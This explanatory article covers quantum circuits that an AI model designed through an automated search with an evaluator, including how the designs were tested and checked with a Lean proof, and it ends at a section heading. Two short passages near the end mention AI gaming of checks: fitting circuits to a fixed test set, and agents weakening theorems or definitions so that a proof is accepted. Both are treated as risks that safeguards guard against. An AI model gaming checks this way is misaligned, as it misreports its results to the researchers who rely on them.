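# Quantum circuits designed by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 (October 2026)

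## What did the researchers announce, and what is a quantum circuit?

In October 2026, researchers from Harvard University, the AI company Anthropic and the quantum-computing company QuEra Computing published a set of quantum circuits that Anthropic's AI model Claude Mythos 5 had designed. A quantum circuit is a program for a quantum computer, a fixed list of elementary operations on the machine's memory. The model's task was to make eight such programs need fewer resources to run than the best published versions.

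*Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models*, a preprint by Gu, Kemeny and colleagues dated 15 October 2026, reports results for eight building blocks, which are subroutines that larger quantum algorithms use repeatedly. For seven of them, the new circuits need both fewer qubits (the quantum counterpart of bits) and fewer Toffoli gates (a resource-intensive operation on three qubits) than the best earlier designs. For the eighth, modular inversion, the search produced a new architecture with a better trade-off between qubits and gates. Modular inversion means finding a number whose product with a given number leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by a prime. If the prime is 7, the inverse of 3 is 5, because 3 × 5 = 15, and 15 divided by 7 leaves a remainder of 1.

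Andi Gu of Harvard led the work as a member of Anthropic's STEM Fellows Program, according to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), a post published the day after the preprint. Alek Kemeny, a quantum physicist at Anthropic, was the mentor. The other team members were Susanne Yelin of Harvard and Mikhail Lukin of Harvard and QuEra. The team gave Claude a plain-language specification of each circuit, and an ordinary computer program checked and scored Claude's designs.

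The Taiwanese reporter 林 (2026), in *Claude提出新量子電路，如何省下計算過程的「草稿」？*, describes the results as circuit designs and resource estimates; none comes from a run on a quantum computer. Today's machines have hundreds to thousands of qubits, which Anthropic calls too few for many of the algorithms that promise an advantage over ordinary computers. A more efficient circuit reduces the size of the machine such an algorithm needs, but it doesn't improve the machine itself. The Russian technology journalist Antipov (2026), in *53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами*, points out that qubits still lose their state to noise and that a practical computer still needs error correction and complicated control electronics.

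### Qubits, gates and circuits

An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1. A qubit can also be in a superposition, a weighted combination of the two, which physicists write as α|0⟩ + β|1⟩. The weights α and β, called amplitudes, satisfy |α|² + |β|² = 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 with probability |α|² and 1 with probability |β|². The measurement ends the superposition and leaves the qubit in the state that matches the result, |0⟩ or |1⟩.

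Unlike probabilities, amplitudes can be negative or complex. If a computation can reach the same outcome by two routes, and one contributes +1/2 and the other −1/2, the contributions cancel and the outcome never occurs. This is called interference. Quantum algorithms depend on arranging the computation so that contributions to wrong answers mostly cancel and contributions to right answers reinforce each other.

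A group of n qubits has one amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ possible strings of n bits, so three qubits have eight amplitudes and 300 qubits have more than any ordinary computer could store. Qubits are called entangled when their joint state cannot be broken down into a separate state for each qubit. In the entangled two-qubit state (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, measuring either qubit gives a random bit, but the two bits always match.

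A gate is an elementary operation on one or a few qubits. The NOT gate swaps 0 and 1. The controlled-NOT gate, or CNOT, flips a target qubit if a control qubit is 1. The Hadamard gate, which has no classical counterpart, turns |0⟩ into (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and |1⟩ into (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Two Hadamard gates in a row bring |0⟩ back to |0⟩, because the two contributions to |1⟩ have opposite signs and cancel.

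A circuit is an ordered list of gates, along with the qubits each gate acts on. The gates are operations the machine performs one after another on qubits that stay more or less in place, so the word "circuit" is a bit misleading in suggesting wiring.

### No branching and no erasing

Many quantum algorithms have to perform ordinary computations, such as adding numbers or looking up a table entry, on data in superposition. Gu and colleagues describe two constraints that make this harder than it sounds.

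A quantum circuit cannot branch on an intermediate value. A classical program can test whether a number x is odd and then run one piece of code or another. In a quantum circuit, x may be in a superposition of odd and even values, and measuring whether it is odd would destroy that superposition. So the designer puts both pieces of code into the gate sequence and gives each a control qubit that switches its effect on or off. The machine carries out all the gates, including those whose effect is switched off.

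Suppose that one input in a hundred takes 1,000 gates, while the rest take 100. A classical program averages 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 100 = 109 gates per input. The quantum circuit performs 1,100 gates every time, plus extra gates for the controls. Loops have the same problem, since they have to run for as many rounds as the slowest input needs. If a wrong answer on one input in a hundred were acceptable, the designer could leave out the 1,000-gate case and use only 100 gates. Gu and colleagues save gates this way on tasks that permit a small error, though the limits are much tighter than one in a hundred.

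The circuit also cannot overwrite or discard an intermediate value, because every quantum gate is reversible, meaning that its input can always be worked out from its output. Setting a bit to 0 is not reversible, because the bit could have been 0 or 1 before. The ordinary AND operation, which gives 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, is not reversible either, because an output of 0 could have come from 00, 01 or 10.

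The Toffoli gate, which Tommaso Toffoli introduced in 1980, avoids this problem by keeping the inputs. It acts on two control bits, a and b, and a target bit, t, and flips t if a and b are both 1. In symbols, t becomes t ⊕ ab, where ab is the AND of a and b, and ⊕ is addition in which 1 + 1 gives 0.

| a | b | t before | t after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
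| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The gate changes the bits only in the last two rows. If t starts at 0, it ends up holding a AND b. Applying the gate a second time undoes the first. With NOT gates and enough spare bits that start in a known state, Toffoli gates can reproduce any classical computation.

### A worked example: the AND of three bits

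Suppose a circuit has to compute the AND of three bits a, b and c and store the answer in a qubit r. A Toffoli gate has only two controls, so the circuit also needs a temporary qubit t to hold the intermediate value ab. Both t and r start at 0.

| Step | Gate | t afterwards | r afterwards | Toffoli gates so far | Qubits in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Compute | Toffoli on a, b, target t | ab | 0 | 1 | 4 |
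| Write the answer out | Toffoli on t, c, target r | ab | abc | 2 | 5 |
| Uncompute | Toffoli on a, b, target t | 0 | abc | 3 | 5, then 4 |

The answer is in r after the second gate, and a classical programmer would stop there. The third gate only returns t to 0. This step is called uncomputation, and it returns temporary qubits to their starting value so that no intermediate results stay entangled with the answer. Another part of the program can then use t.

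IBM Quantum's *Classical computations on quantum computers*, a page of the company's online course, explains how the same idea works for any classical computation. The designer replaces each AND with a Toffoli gate that has its own workspace qubit, copies the final answer onto fresh qubits with CNOT gates, then runs everything before the copying in reverse. For the AND of three bits, this recipe takes four Toffoli gates, one CNOT and six qubits. The circuit in the table saves one Toffoli gate and one qubit by writing the answer directly into r. Real circuits have thousands of places where similar savings are possible, and many of them are much harder to spot.

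Skipping the last gate, which returns t to 0, can disrupt a larger algorithm even when the answer r is correct. For example, let b = 1 and c = 0, and let a be in the superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. Then r is 0 whatever a is. Suppose the larger algorithm now applies a Hadamard gate to a. If t is back at 0, the two contributions to a = 1 cancel, and measuring a always gives 0.

Without the last gate, t still holds a copy of a, and the state before the Hadamard gate is (|00⟩ + |11⟩)/√2, with a written first and t second. The Hadamard gate turns this into

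½ (|00⟩ + |10⟩ + |01⟩ − |11⟩).

The contributions to a = 1 are still +½ and −½, but one goes with t = 0 and the other with t = 1. They belong to different states of the machine, so they no longer cancel, and measuring a now gives 0 or 1 with equal probability. The circuit computed the right answer, but the value it left in t broke the algorithm that used it. IBM Quantum calls such leftover values garbage for this reason. Resetting t to 0 would not help, because a reset moves the information into the surroundings and leaves a entangled with them.

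### Keeping values or computing them again

Temporary values occupy qubits until the circuit uncomputes them. The designer can free qubits sooner by uncomputing a value early, but the circuit often has to compute that value again later, which takes more gates.

A four-stage calculation shows the trade-off. Each stage uses the previous stage's result and writes its own into a new register (a block of qubits that holds one number). To compute or uncompute a result, the circuit needs the previous result to be stored. The simple plan is to run stages 1, 2, 3 and 4 and then uncompute 3, 2 and 1, which leaves only the input and the final answer. This requires seven stage-runs and storage for up to four results at once.

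A thriftier plan goes like this:

1. Compute results 1 and 2, then uncompute 1.
2. Compute results 3 and 4, then uncompute 3.
3. Compute result 1 a second time, because the circuit needs it to get rid of 2. Uncompute 2, then 1.

This plan runs stages nine times in total, but no more than three results exist at once. Longer calculations allow more such plans, and choosing among them is a large part of circuit design. *Reqomp* (2024), a method from ETH Zurich, automates this choice for a given circuit and offers a range of trade-offs between the number of qubits and the number of gates.

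Using extra qubits can greatly reduce the number of gates a circuit needs. *Trading T gates for dirty qubits in state preparation and unitary synthesis* (2024) studies how to load a table of classical data into a quantum state. For this task, spare qubits can at best reduce the number of T gates, which are resource-intensive, to roughly the square root of what earlier methods without spare qubits needed. "Dirty" qubits are ones that the circuit borrows while they hold other data and later returns unchanged.

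A circuit doesn't have to store values that it can compute from other numbers it has to keep anyway. Claude's design for modular inversion uses this fact.

### Why Toffoli gates are expensive

Physical qubits are so prone to error that a large computation will have to use logical qubits. Each logical qubit spreads its information over many physical qubits, which lets the machine find and correct errors during the computation. All the qubits in Claude's designs are logical qubits.

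With error correction, some gates need much more time and hardware than others. NOT, CNOT and Hadamard belong to a family called Clifford gates, which the usual error-correcting codes can carry out on logical qubits with little overhead. But an ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit that starts from simple states and uses only Clifford gates, so a quantum computer needs at least one gate from outside the family to do anything an ordinary computer can't do efficiently. The usual choices are the Toffoli gate and the T gate, which leaves |0⟩ unchanged and rotates the phase of |1⟩ by an eighth of a turn.

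For each of these gates, the machine typically prepares, tests and purifies a special resource state in a separate area called a magic state factory, then uses up that state to perform the gate. *Efficient magic state factories with a catalyzed |CCZ⟩ to 2|T⟩ transformation* (2019) presents a faster factory for the states that Toffoli gates use up, and gives Shor's algorithm, the best-known quantum attack on today's cryptography, as an example of an algorithm whose running time depends mainly on Toffoli gates.

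A Toffoli gate is built from T gates and Clifford gates, and the number of T gates it needs depends on how the circuit uses it. In *Halving the cost of quantum addition* (2018), Craig Gidney of Google showed how to store the AND of two qubits in a temporary qubit with four T gates and later erase it with none. To erase it, the circuit measures the temporary qubit so that the result is a random bit with no information about the data, then uses Clifford gates to repair any wrong sign. This halved the number of T gates needed to add two n-bit numbers, from about 8n to about 4n. In the three-bit example, a measurement and Clifford gates could replace the last of the three Toffoli gates. The gate count for uncomputation therefore depends on which techniques the counting rules allow, and two published counts are comparable only if they follow the same rules.

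### Three measures of cost

The Toffoli count is the number of Toffoli gates in a circuit, and it is a rough measure of running time. The peak qubit count is the largest number of logical qubits in use at any moment, which determines how large a machine the circuit needs. 林 reports that the search scored circuits by the product of these two counts, with lower scores being better. For the three-bit AND, the product is 3 × 5 = 15, compared with 4 × 6 = 24 for the general recipe. One of Claude's circuits for elliptic-curve arithmetic uses 4,006,673 Toffoli gates and 935 qubits at its peak, for a score of about 3.7 billion.

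The better of two designs can depend on the measure used. Suppose each run of a stage in the four-stage calculation takes 1,000 Toffoli gates, and each register, including the input register, has 100 qubits.

| Plan | Toffoli count | Peak qubit count | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all results | 7,000 | 500 | 3,500,000 |
| Recompute result 1 | 9,000 | 400 | 3,600,000 |

Keeping all the results uses fewer gates and gets a slightly better combined score, but recomputing uses fewer qubits and is the only plan that can run on a machine with 450 logical qubits. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the right score depends on the hardware and the application.

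The narrow win on combined cost also depends on counting the input register. If the count leaves it out, because the input would be there anyway, the peaks fall to 400 and 300 qubits, and the combined costs become 2,800,000 and 2,700,000. This reverses the order, even though no gates have changed.

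## How did the automated design loop work?

Software for shrinking quantum circuits existed long before Claude's designs. It typically takes a correct circuit and applies rewrites from a fixed list. Each rewrite replaces a group of gates with one that uses fewer resources and has exactly the same effect. For example, if two identical Toffoli gates are adjacent, the program deletes both because the second undoes the first.

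Gu and colleagues explain why these programs only make changes known to preserve what a circuit does. Testing an unfamiliar quantum circuit directly can require either a classical simulation whose computing requirements grow exponentially or a large working quantum computer. A circuit produced by safe rewrites doesn't need this test, but it remains a variation on the original. The rewrites can't remove gates that only a rare input needs, because that would change what the circuit does to that input. They are also unlikely to turn one algorithm into a very different one, even if both give the same answers, because many of the intermediate steps would make the circuit worse.

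Claude could propose completely new circuits, and a separate program, called the evaluator, rejected the ones that didn't work. The circuits use a limited set of operations, so an ordinary computer can test them without simulating a full quantum state.

### One round of the search

In the code that the team released, 林 found task rules, reference functions that define the correct answers, candidate circuits and testing tools. A round of the search went roughly like this:

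1. Claude worked from the plain-language task description and, after the first attempt, from the results of earlier ones.
2. It wrote a Python program that generates a circuit.
3. The evaluator tested the circuit and counted its Toffoli gates and qubits.
4. Claude received a list of errors and a score, the combined cost of gates and qubits.
5. The search kept the useful candidates, and Claude revised its design or tried another.

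Claude wrote programs to generate the circuits because the circuits are far too long to write out. A circuit for elliptic-curve arithmetic can have millions of Toffoli gates, but most belong to repeating patterns, and a short Python loop can produce a pattern thousands of times.

*Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (Lahiri and Marquardt, 2026) describes a similar search for a different kind of circuit and gives other advantages of using programs. A program that takes the number of qubits as an input can describe a whole family of circuits. Language models have also seen a great deal of code in training. And people can follow the reasoning in a program much more easily than in a bare list of gates. Lahiri and Marquardt tell their model to explain the logic of each design in a note inside the program.

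### A small example

Suppose the task is to compute the AND of four bits, a, b, c and d, and to store it in a qubit r that starts at 0. Here are three designs that a search might produce:

- **Design A** stores ab in one temporary qubit and abc in another, then uses abc and d to write the answer into r. It stops there.
- **Design B** does the same, then uncomputes both temporary qubits.
- **Design C** has only one temporary qubit, t, which holds ab. It borrows the input qubit a as extra workspace while it combines t, c and d, returns a to its original value, and finally uncomputes t.

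The borrowing in design C takes four Toffoli gates. The first adds tc to a (in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0), and the second adds the new a times d to r, so r holds ad + tcd. Running the same two gates again restores a and adds ad to r a second time. The two copies of ad cancel, leaving the answer, tcd, in r.

| Design | Toffoli count | Peak qubit count | Combined cost | Evaluator's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
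| A | 3 | 7 | 21 | Rejected: temporary qubits not cleared |
| B | 5 | 7 | 35 | Accepted |
| C | 6 | 6 | 36 | Accepted |

Four bits have only 16 possible values, so the evaluator can try them all. Design A has the lowest cost and always gives the right answer, so a search based only on answers and costs would choose it. The evaluator rejects it because of the values left in the temporary qubits, and the error message points the model to the two missing gates that would turn design A into design B.

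Design B then beats design C by one point. A search that kept only the best circuit would discard design C and the idea of borrowing an input qubit. Keeping more than one candidate is worthwhile because that idea might work well combined with something else in a later round.

### Where the method comes from

Gu and colleagues call their method an evolutionary framework. An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidate solutions, alters copies of them, scores the copies and uses the better ones to start the next round. Older versions made random alterations, which work badly on computer programs because a random change usually breaks the program. A language model can make targeted changes, such as replacing a slow subroutine with a known faster one.

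Lahiri and Marquardt trace this use of language models to FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system from 2023, and its successor AlphaEvolve. FunSearch paired a language model that supplied ideas with an evaluator that filtered out the wrong ones. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes the later system as a coding agent that applies the same combination to mathematics and practical computing.

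Several groups have used OpenEvolve, an open-source implementation of AlphaEvolve, for quantum problems. IBM Research used it to look for new error-correcting codes. *AI-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Autonomous Quantum Algorithm Discovery* describes a version that repeatedly mutates candidates, evaluates them on a fast quantum-circuit simulator, and selects among them.

The newer systems let the model do more in each round. The original FunSearch prompted its model for a program and scored the result. Lahiri and Marquardt's model can write and run its own Python code, and can call the checking program any number of times before it submits a design. It also writes notes that go into the next round's prompt, so that it doesn't have to rediscover earlier findings.

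Claude also ran simulations to guide its designs. Antipov reports that for one task, a decoder used in quantum optimisation, it ran 403 million of them to find out how much temporary storage the circuit would need in practice. The evaluator's score only measures the resources a finished design uses, so Claude used the simulations to work out which design needing fewer resources was worth building.

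### The 53-hour run

Claude's longest documented effort was a search of about 53 hours on elliptic-curve point addition. This operation combines two points on a curve, and quantum attacks on elliptic-curve cryptography repeat it many times.

Modular inversion uses more resources than any other part of point addition. Ordinary computers can do it with a method called divsteps, which Daniel Bernstein and Bo-Yin Yang published in 2019. The method consists of many similar steps, and the numbers at each step determine which of several branches the calculation takes. To run a step backwards, a reversible circuit has to know which branch it took. Storing every choice makes this possible but uses many qubits.

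Claude's idea was to work out the earlier choices from the numbers the circuit still holds. According to Antipov, Claude's first rules worked only on small examples. Claude then analyzed the problem mathematically, derived new algebraic relations and found a formula for recovering past steps. It tested the formula numerically, then wrote a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a mathematical argument.

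This sequence is closer to how a mathematician works than to evolution by small changes. Trial and error can show that a rule breaks down on larger numbers, but it doesn't supply a better rule. It is also hard to reach a general formula by adjusting one that happens to work for small numbers, because the two may have little in common. The score gave Claude a reason to look for a more efficient way to reverse the steps, and Claude worked out the algebra.

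### What "largely on its own" means

Anthropic describes Claude as "working largely on its own". Claude chose the approach, wrote the code, read the errors and decided what to change, normally without anyone intervening between proposals. For the 53-hour run, Anthropic lists two kinds of human involvement, which 林 summarises as an initial brief and occasional requests to explore more widely.

A request of that kind leaves Claude to find a better approach, but it includes a judgement Claude hadn't made by itself, that the search had become too narrow. If the search is stuck, even a short request like this could matter a good deal.

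People also defined the problem by picking the eight tasks, writing the specifications and supplying the evaluator. They decided how often a circuit could give a wrong answer, which limited the savings Claude could make on rare inputs.

The choice of score also had a large effect. Because the score multiplies the number of qubits by the number of Toffoli gates, a 10% cut in either is worth the same. A design can use twice as many qubits and still win if it needs fewer than half as many Toffoli gates. Lahiri and Marquardt, whose circuits have to stop small faults from spreading, made a different choice. For circuits that prepare an encoded quantum state, they rank designs first by the number of dangerous faults that go undetected, and use circuit length only to break ties.

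Claude had wide freedom in designing each circuit but very little say in what counted as a good one. This is substantial independence for a design problem, though less than that of a researcher who also chooses the problem and decides how to judge success.

### Getting Claude to try unfamiliar designs

The requests to explore more widely suggest that Claude tended to stay with approaches it already knew. This would not be surprising, since a language model's first ideas come from patterns in its training data. *Quantum Circuit Generation via test-time learning with large language models* (2026) describes a system that may have had the same tendency. It designed circuits to produce highly entangled states, and many of its best circuits resembled well-known textbook constructions. The paper attributes this partly to the model's prior knowledge and partly to the entanglement measure used, which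 favours the states those constructions produce.

Starting from a familiar design can make it harder for a search to beat the best published circuits, though it is often sensible. Researchers have usually spent years improving the standard approach, so a new architecture tends to look worse at first. Suppose the standard design has a combined score of 100, where lower is better. The first working version of a new architecture scores 140, and 20 rounds of improvement would bring it down to 60. A search that always continues from the circuit with the lowest score would abandon the new architecture immediately and never reach the better design.

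Claude's search reduced this risk by pursuing several approaches at once and keeping useful candidates from each. One way to do this is to divide the programs into separate groups, called islands, which develop side by side, as Lahiri and Marquardt's system does. The best programs from each island periodically move to neighbouring ones. This gives an unusual design time to improve before it competes with the rest, while still letting good ideas spread.

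When the model explores approaches in parallel, it spends time on many that will lead nowhere. Parallel exploration also can't help if every branch starts from the same familiar idea. In that case, it may still help for a person to ask for something different.

### How much came from the model?

A successful search alone doesn't show how much the language model contributed and how much the procedure around it did. A weaker model might have found some of the same circuits with enough attempts and a good evaluator. Claude might also have found some of them in a single long session, without a population of candidates. Finding out requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a system and measures what changes.

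*Quantum Circuit Generation via test-time learning with large language models* includes an experiment of this kind. Its system asks a model to improve a circuit repeatedly, tells it how the score has changed, remembers earlier attempts and can restart from the best circuit so far. Removing these parts had very different effects:

| Part removed | Effect |
|---|---|
| Information about changes in the score | Results varied much more between runs, and several runs ended with low scores |
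| Restarting from the best circuit | Comparatively little |
| Memory of earlier attempts | The search became a series of unrelated guesses and would have needed far too many evaluations |

Even so, the model reached a score of 0.99 out of 1 without feedback for circuits with 20 qubits and 35 gates. Feedback mainly made good results more reliable. Its role could be quite different in Claude's tasks, where the circuits are far larger and a good design may depend on new mathematics.

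The 53-hour run gives some indication of how much the model contributed. The evaluator's feedback could include errors and resource use, but not the relations that allow a circuit to recover its past steps. Claude had to derive those, and a procedure that only selects among candidates can't produce a formula that none of them contains. It's harder to judge the model's contribution to improvements that came from many small savings, because a less capable model might have found them through persistent trial and error.

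Settling the matter would take repeated searches on the same tasks, some with other models in place of Claude and some with parts of the loop switched off. That would be much more work than checking the circuits. 林 points out that anyone with a background in Python and quantum computing can rerun the tests on an ordinary computer, while a new search also needs model calls and computing resources.

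## How can an ordinary computer check a circuit this large?

To simulate an arbitrary quantum circuit, an ordinary computer has to store an amplitude for every string of bits the qubits could hold. Forty qubits have about 1.1 trillion amplitudes, which fill roughly 18 terabytes at 16 bytes each, and each additional qubit doubles that. For Claude's 935-qubit point-addition circuit, the number of amplitudes has 282 digits. Khattar, Rubin and colleagues at Google Quantum AI, who have built their own program for testing circuits that AI agents design, put the practical limit for checking general circuits at roughly 40 qubits (*Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations*, 2026).

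Claude's circuits are much easier to test because their NOT, CNOT and Toffoli gates each turn a bit string into exactly one bit string. A Hadamard gate turns one bit string into a combination of two, and a long series of them can spread the state over every possible string. For example, the earlier circuit computes the AND of a, b and c using a temporary qubit t and an answer qubit r. If a and b are 1 and c is 0, the five qubits start as 11000. The first Toffoli gate changes this to 11010, the second does nothing because c is 0, and the third changes it back to 11000. An ordinary computer can follow this run with five bits of memory and three simple updates.

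The circuits can also contain gates that change only the sign of an amplitude. The Z gate flips the sign if its qubit is 1, and the controlled-Z gate flips it if both of its qubits are 1. One extra bit can record the sign. According to 林's description of the released code, the evaluator tracks a set of bits and a sign through each sampled run and never stores a full quantum state.

*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) named circuits with this property kickmix circuits. The time to simulate one run grows only in proportion to the number of gates. Khattar and colleagues pack 64 to 512 runs together so that one processor instruction updates all of them. Their program ran 102,400 tests of an 86-million-gate decoder in 150 seconds on a single processor core.

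These tests use definite bit strings as inputs, while the real algorithm will supply superpositions of them. The tests still apply because a quantum circuit acts on each string in a superposition separately and then adds up the results. A circuit that handles every string correctly, which requires more than producing the right answer, will therefore handle every superposition correctly too.

### Output, phase and cleanup

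The evaluator compares each run with the task's reference function. For point addition, 林 lists three things that it checks:

- **Output:** the coordinates of the resulting point are right.
- **Phase:** the sign is right.
- **Cleanup:** every temporary qubit is back at 0.

Design A in the four-bit example gave the right output but failed the cleanup check. A circuit can also get every bit right, clear its temporary qubits and still have the wrong sign. This is a risk with measurement-based uncomputation, which clears a temporary qubit by measuring it and is the technique behind Gidney's more efficient addition circuits.

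In the three-bit AND, these steps replace the last Toffoli gate and return t from ab to 0:

1. Apply a Hadamard gate to t. This gives (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 if t was 0, and (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2 if t was 1.
2. Measure t. The result, m, is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it reveals nothing about a or b. But if m is 1, every part of the superposition in which t was 1 picks up a minus sign.
3. Set t to 0. This is safe now, because the measurement has left t in a known state.
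4. If m is 1, apply a controlled-Z gate to a and b. It flips the sign wherever both are 1, which is exactly where the unwanted minus sign is.

Suppose a designer leaves out step 4, a mistake that only the phase check can catch. Let b = 1 and c = 0, and let a be in the superposition (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2. The answer r is 0, as it should be, and t is back at 0. If m was 0, nothing is wrong, but if m was 1, a is now in the state (|0⟩ − |1⟩)/√2. Applying a Hadamard gate to a and then measuring it should give 0 every time, but in this case it gives 1 every time.

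Khattar and colleagues' simulator follows one bit string at a time, so it can't represent the superposition in step 1. Instead, it picks m at random, flips the recorded sign if m and t are both 1, and sets t to 0. The circuit's correction, if included, then flips the sign back. Without the correction, the test fails half the time when t was 1. The simulator also flips the sign at random when a circuit simply resets a temporary qubit that is still 1, so a design can't pass the cleanup check by forcing its leftover values to 0.

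Some gates run only after one of the two measurement results, so the gate count can vary between runs. Khattar and colleagues use the average over all test runs.

### How many tests are enough?

For a small circuit, the evaluator can try every input. One of Google's benchmarks, an inverse square root for simulating electrons, has 3,133,452 inputs. Because the measurement results are random, the test program runs the circuit 64 times on each input, or about 200 million times in total.

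Nobody can test every input for point addition, because a 256-bit elliptic curve has roughly 10⁷⁷ points, so the evaluator has to use a sample. The published rule, which 林 found in the test code, allows at most 20 failures in 100,000 sampled inputs, or 0.02%.

A circuit that passes may still have a true failure rate somewhat above 0.02%, because the sample may have been lucky. If the inputs are independent, the chances are as follows:

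| True failure rate | Expected failures in 100,000 tests | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 10 | 99.8% |
| 0.02% | 20 | 56% |
| 0.03% | 30 | 3.5% |
| 0.05% | 50 | about 1 in 800,000 |

Statisticians usually start from the test result and ask which failure rates it rules out. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that few failures or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. For 20 failures in 100,000 tests, the bound is about 0.03%, or 29 expected failures. For no failures, the bound p satisfies (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives about 3 in 100,000, or 0.003%.

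These bounds apply to one test of one finished design, but a search tests many designs. A circuit with a true failure rate of 0.03% passes about one time in 28, so a search that produces a few dozen such variants will probably include one that passes. Testing the final design again on new inputs corrects for this. Khattar and colleagues, who built their tests for a public competition, instead require much higher confidence, with the chance of a misleading result set at 2⁻¹²⁸. At that level, 102,400 tests without a failure show only that the true failure rate is below 0.1%.

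### What a failure budget buys and what it costs

A circuit's failure budget is the small share of inputs it may get wrong. In the divsteps circuit for modular inversion, every input finishes within 590 rounds, but 林 reports that the circuit runs only 533, nearly 10% fewer. Inputs that need more rounds come out wrong and count against the budget. Antipov describes a similar choice in Claude's decoder, which runs out of storage about once in 10,000 runs. Designers can also drop carries that rarely affect an addition, or store intermediate numbers with fewer bits.

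A wrong answer on a few inputs slightly damages the whole superposition. To see by how much, suppose the algorithm supplies an equal superposition of N inputs. The state it should get back is

(1/√N) Σ |x⟩|f(x)⟩,

where f(x) is the right answer for input x. The real circuit gives some other answer for a share ε of the inputs. Physicists measure the damage with fidelity, the square of the overlap between the two states, which is 1 if they are identical.

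Each input with the right answer adds 1/N to the overlap. An input with a wrong answer adds nothing, because two different bit strings have zero overlap. The total is therefore 1 − ε, and the fidelity is

(1 − ε)² = 1 − 2ε + ε² ≈ 1 − 2ε.

A failure rate of 0.02% therefore lowers the fidelity by about 0.04%. Wrong signs lower it more, because each input with the right bits but the wrong sign subtracts 1/N from the overlap. If all the failures are of this kind, the overlap is 1 − 2ε and the fidelity is about 1 − 4ε. Khattar and colleagues prove that (1 − 2ε)² is the lowest possible fidelity, as long as the circuit gives different outputs for different inputs. Using a circuit with these failure rates once lowers the fidelity very little, but a full algorithm may use it many times.

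Other projects adjust a circuit's cost for its failures instead of setting a limit. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* on a public competition to design point-addition circuits. They adapted one of the best entries for use in a full attack and tested it on 100,000 random inputs. It gave the right result for 99.809% of them, and the 191 failures were more than nine times what Claude's evaluator allows. The team divides the combined cost by the success rate, which raises it from 1.957 billion to 1.961 billion.

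With a fixed limit, a design that fails 5 times scores no better than one that fails 20 times, so a search will tend to use the whole allowance. Dividing by the success rate rewards reliability only slightly. Here, 191 failures add just 0.2% to the score.

### What random tests can miss

Some inputs are so rare that a random sample will almost certainly miss them. The standard formula for adding two points on an elliptic curve divides by the difference between their x-coordinates, so it fails when these are equal. For a random pair of points on a 256-bit curve, the chance of this is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Such pairs do no noticeable harm if they come up just as rarely in the algorithm, but if they come up more often, for example because of the point it starts from, a designer has to know about the special case and test it deliberately.

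More generally, the test inputs have to resemble the ones the circuit will receive in use. The ε in the fidelity calculation is the total probability of the failing inputs in the algorithm's superposition. If a circuit were wrong on only 0.01% of all inputs, but those inputs had 5% of the probability in the algorithm's superposition, the circuit would almost certainly pass the test, with around 10 failures. Using it in the algorithm would then reduce the fidelity by nearly 10%.

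Random points are reasonable test inputs for point addition, because the attack on elliptic-curve cryptography spreads its state across the curve for most of its run. Random inputs would be a poor choice for a decoder, because it only has to handle patterns with a limited number of errors, and most random inputs don't come from such a pattern. Khattar and colleagues therefore specify a separate input distribution for each benchmark. Gu and colleagues have published the rules for each task, so a specialist can check whether the sampled inputs suit the algorithm.

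A search can also fit its designs to the test, even without any intention to cheat. If the evaluator always used the same 100,000 inputs and Claude kept removing rounds until the circuit failed on exactly 20 of those inputs, the circuit would probably fail more often on new ones. A design could even store the answers to a fixed set of tests.

Google's system generates the test inputs from a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the circuit file, so changing a single byte produces a completely new test. An entrant could still keep adding useless gates until an easy set of inputs came up, so the organisers mix a secret value into the hash to prevent this. For Claude's circuits, the simplest safeguard is that the designs are now public and fixed. Anyone can draw new inputs that played no part in the search and check whether the failure rate stays the same.

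### What the Lean proof covers

A proof can cover every input, including those that sampling would miss. This is especially useful for the modular-inversion design, whose early rules failed beyond small examples.

According to 林, the published Lean proof shows that 590 rounds are always enough and establishes the mathematical results the circuit uses to determine which branches it took. The proof does not cover the complete quantum circuit or its resource count, according to the accompanying notes.

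The tests and the proof therefore support different parts of the result. If the Python program connected an adder to the wrong qubits, the theorem would still be true but the circuit would be wrong, and the sampled runs would reveal the error. The proof also doesn't establish how often the finished circuit fails, because that circuit stops after 533 rounds. The evidence that its failure rate is low enough comes from sampling.

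A person still has to make sure that the theorem Lean checks is the right one. In *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents may weaken a theorem, alter a definition or add an assumption to get a proof accepted. Their system at Google DeepMind, which proves the correctness and resource use of entire quantum programs, compares every submission with a specification that the agents can't change.

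### What outsiders can rerun

An outsider can use the released code to regenerate Claude's circuit for a task, repeat the tests and compare the gate and qubit counts with the published ones. 林 cautions that an "OK" in the results file comes from the team's own evaluator.

Running that evaluator again would repeat any mistake it contains. Writing a second simulator from scratch would be a stronger check, and it is practical because each permitted gate changes only a few bits or a sign.

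Outsiders could check much less when Google researchers announced a circuit for attacking elliptic-curve cryptography in March 2026. The researchers withheld the design for security reasons. According to Khattar and colleagues, they released their test program with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that the circuit had passed without revealing its design. Readers could confirm the test result but could not look for flaws in the circuit or try it on their own inputs.

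## What are the eight building blocks, and how much did each improve?

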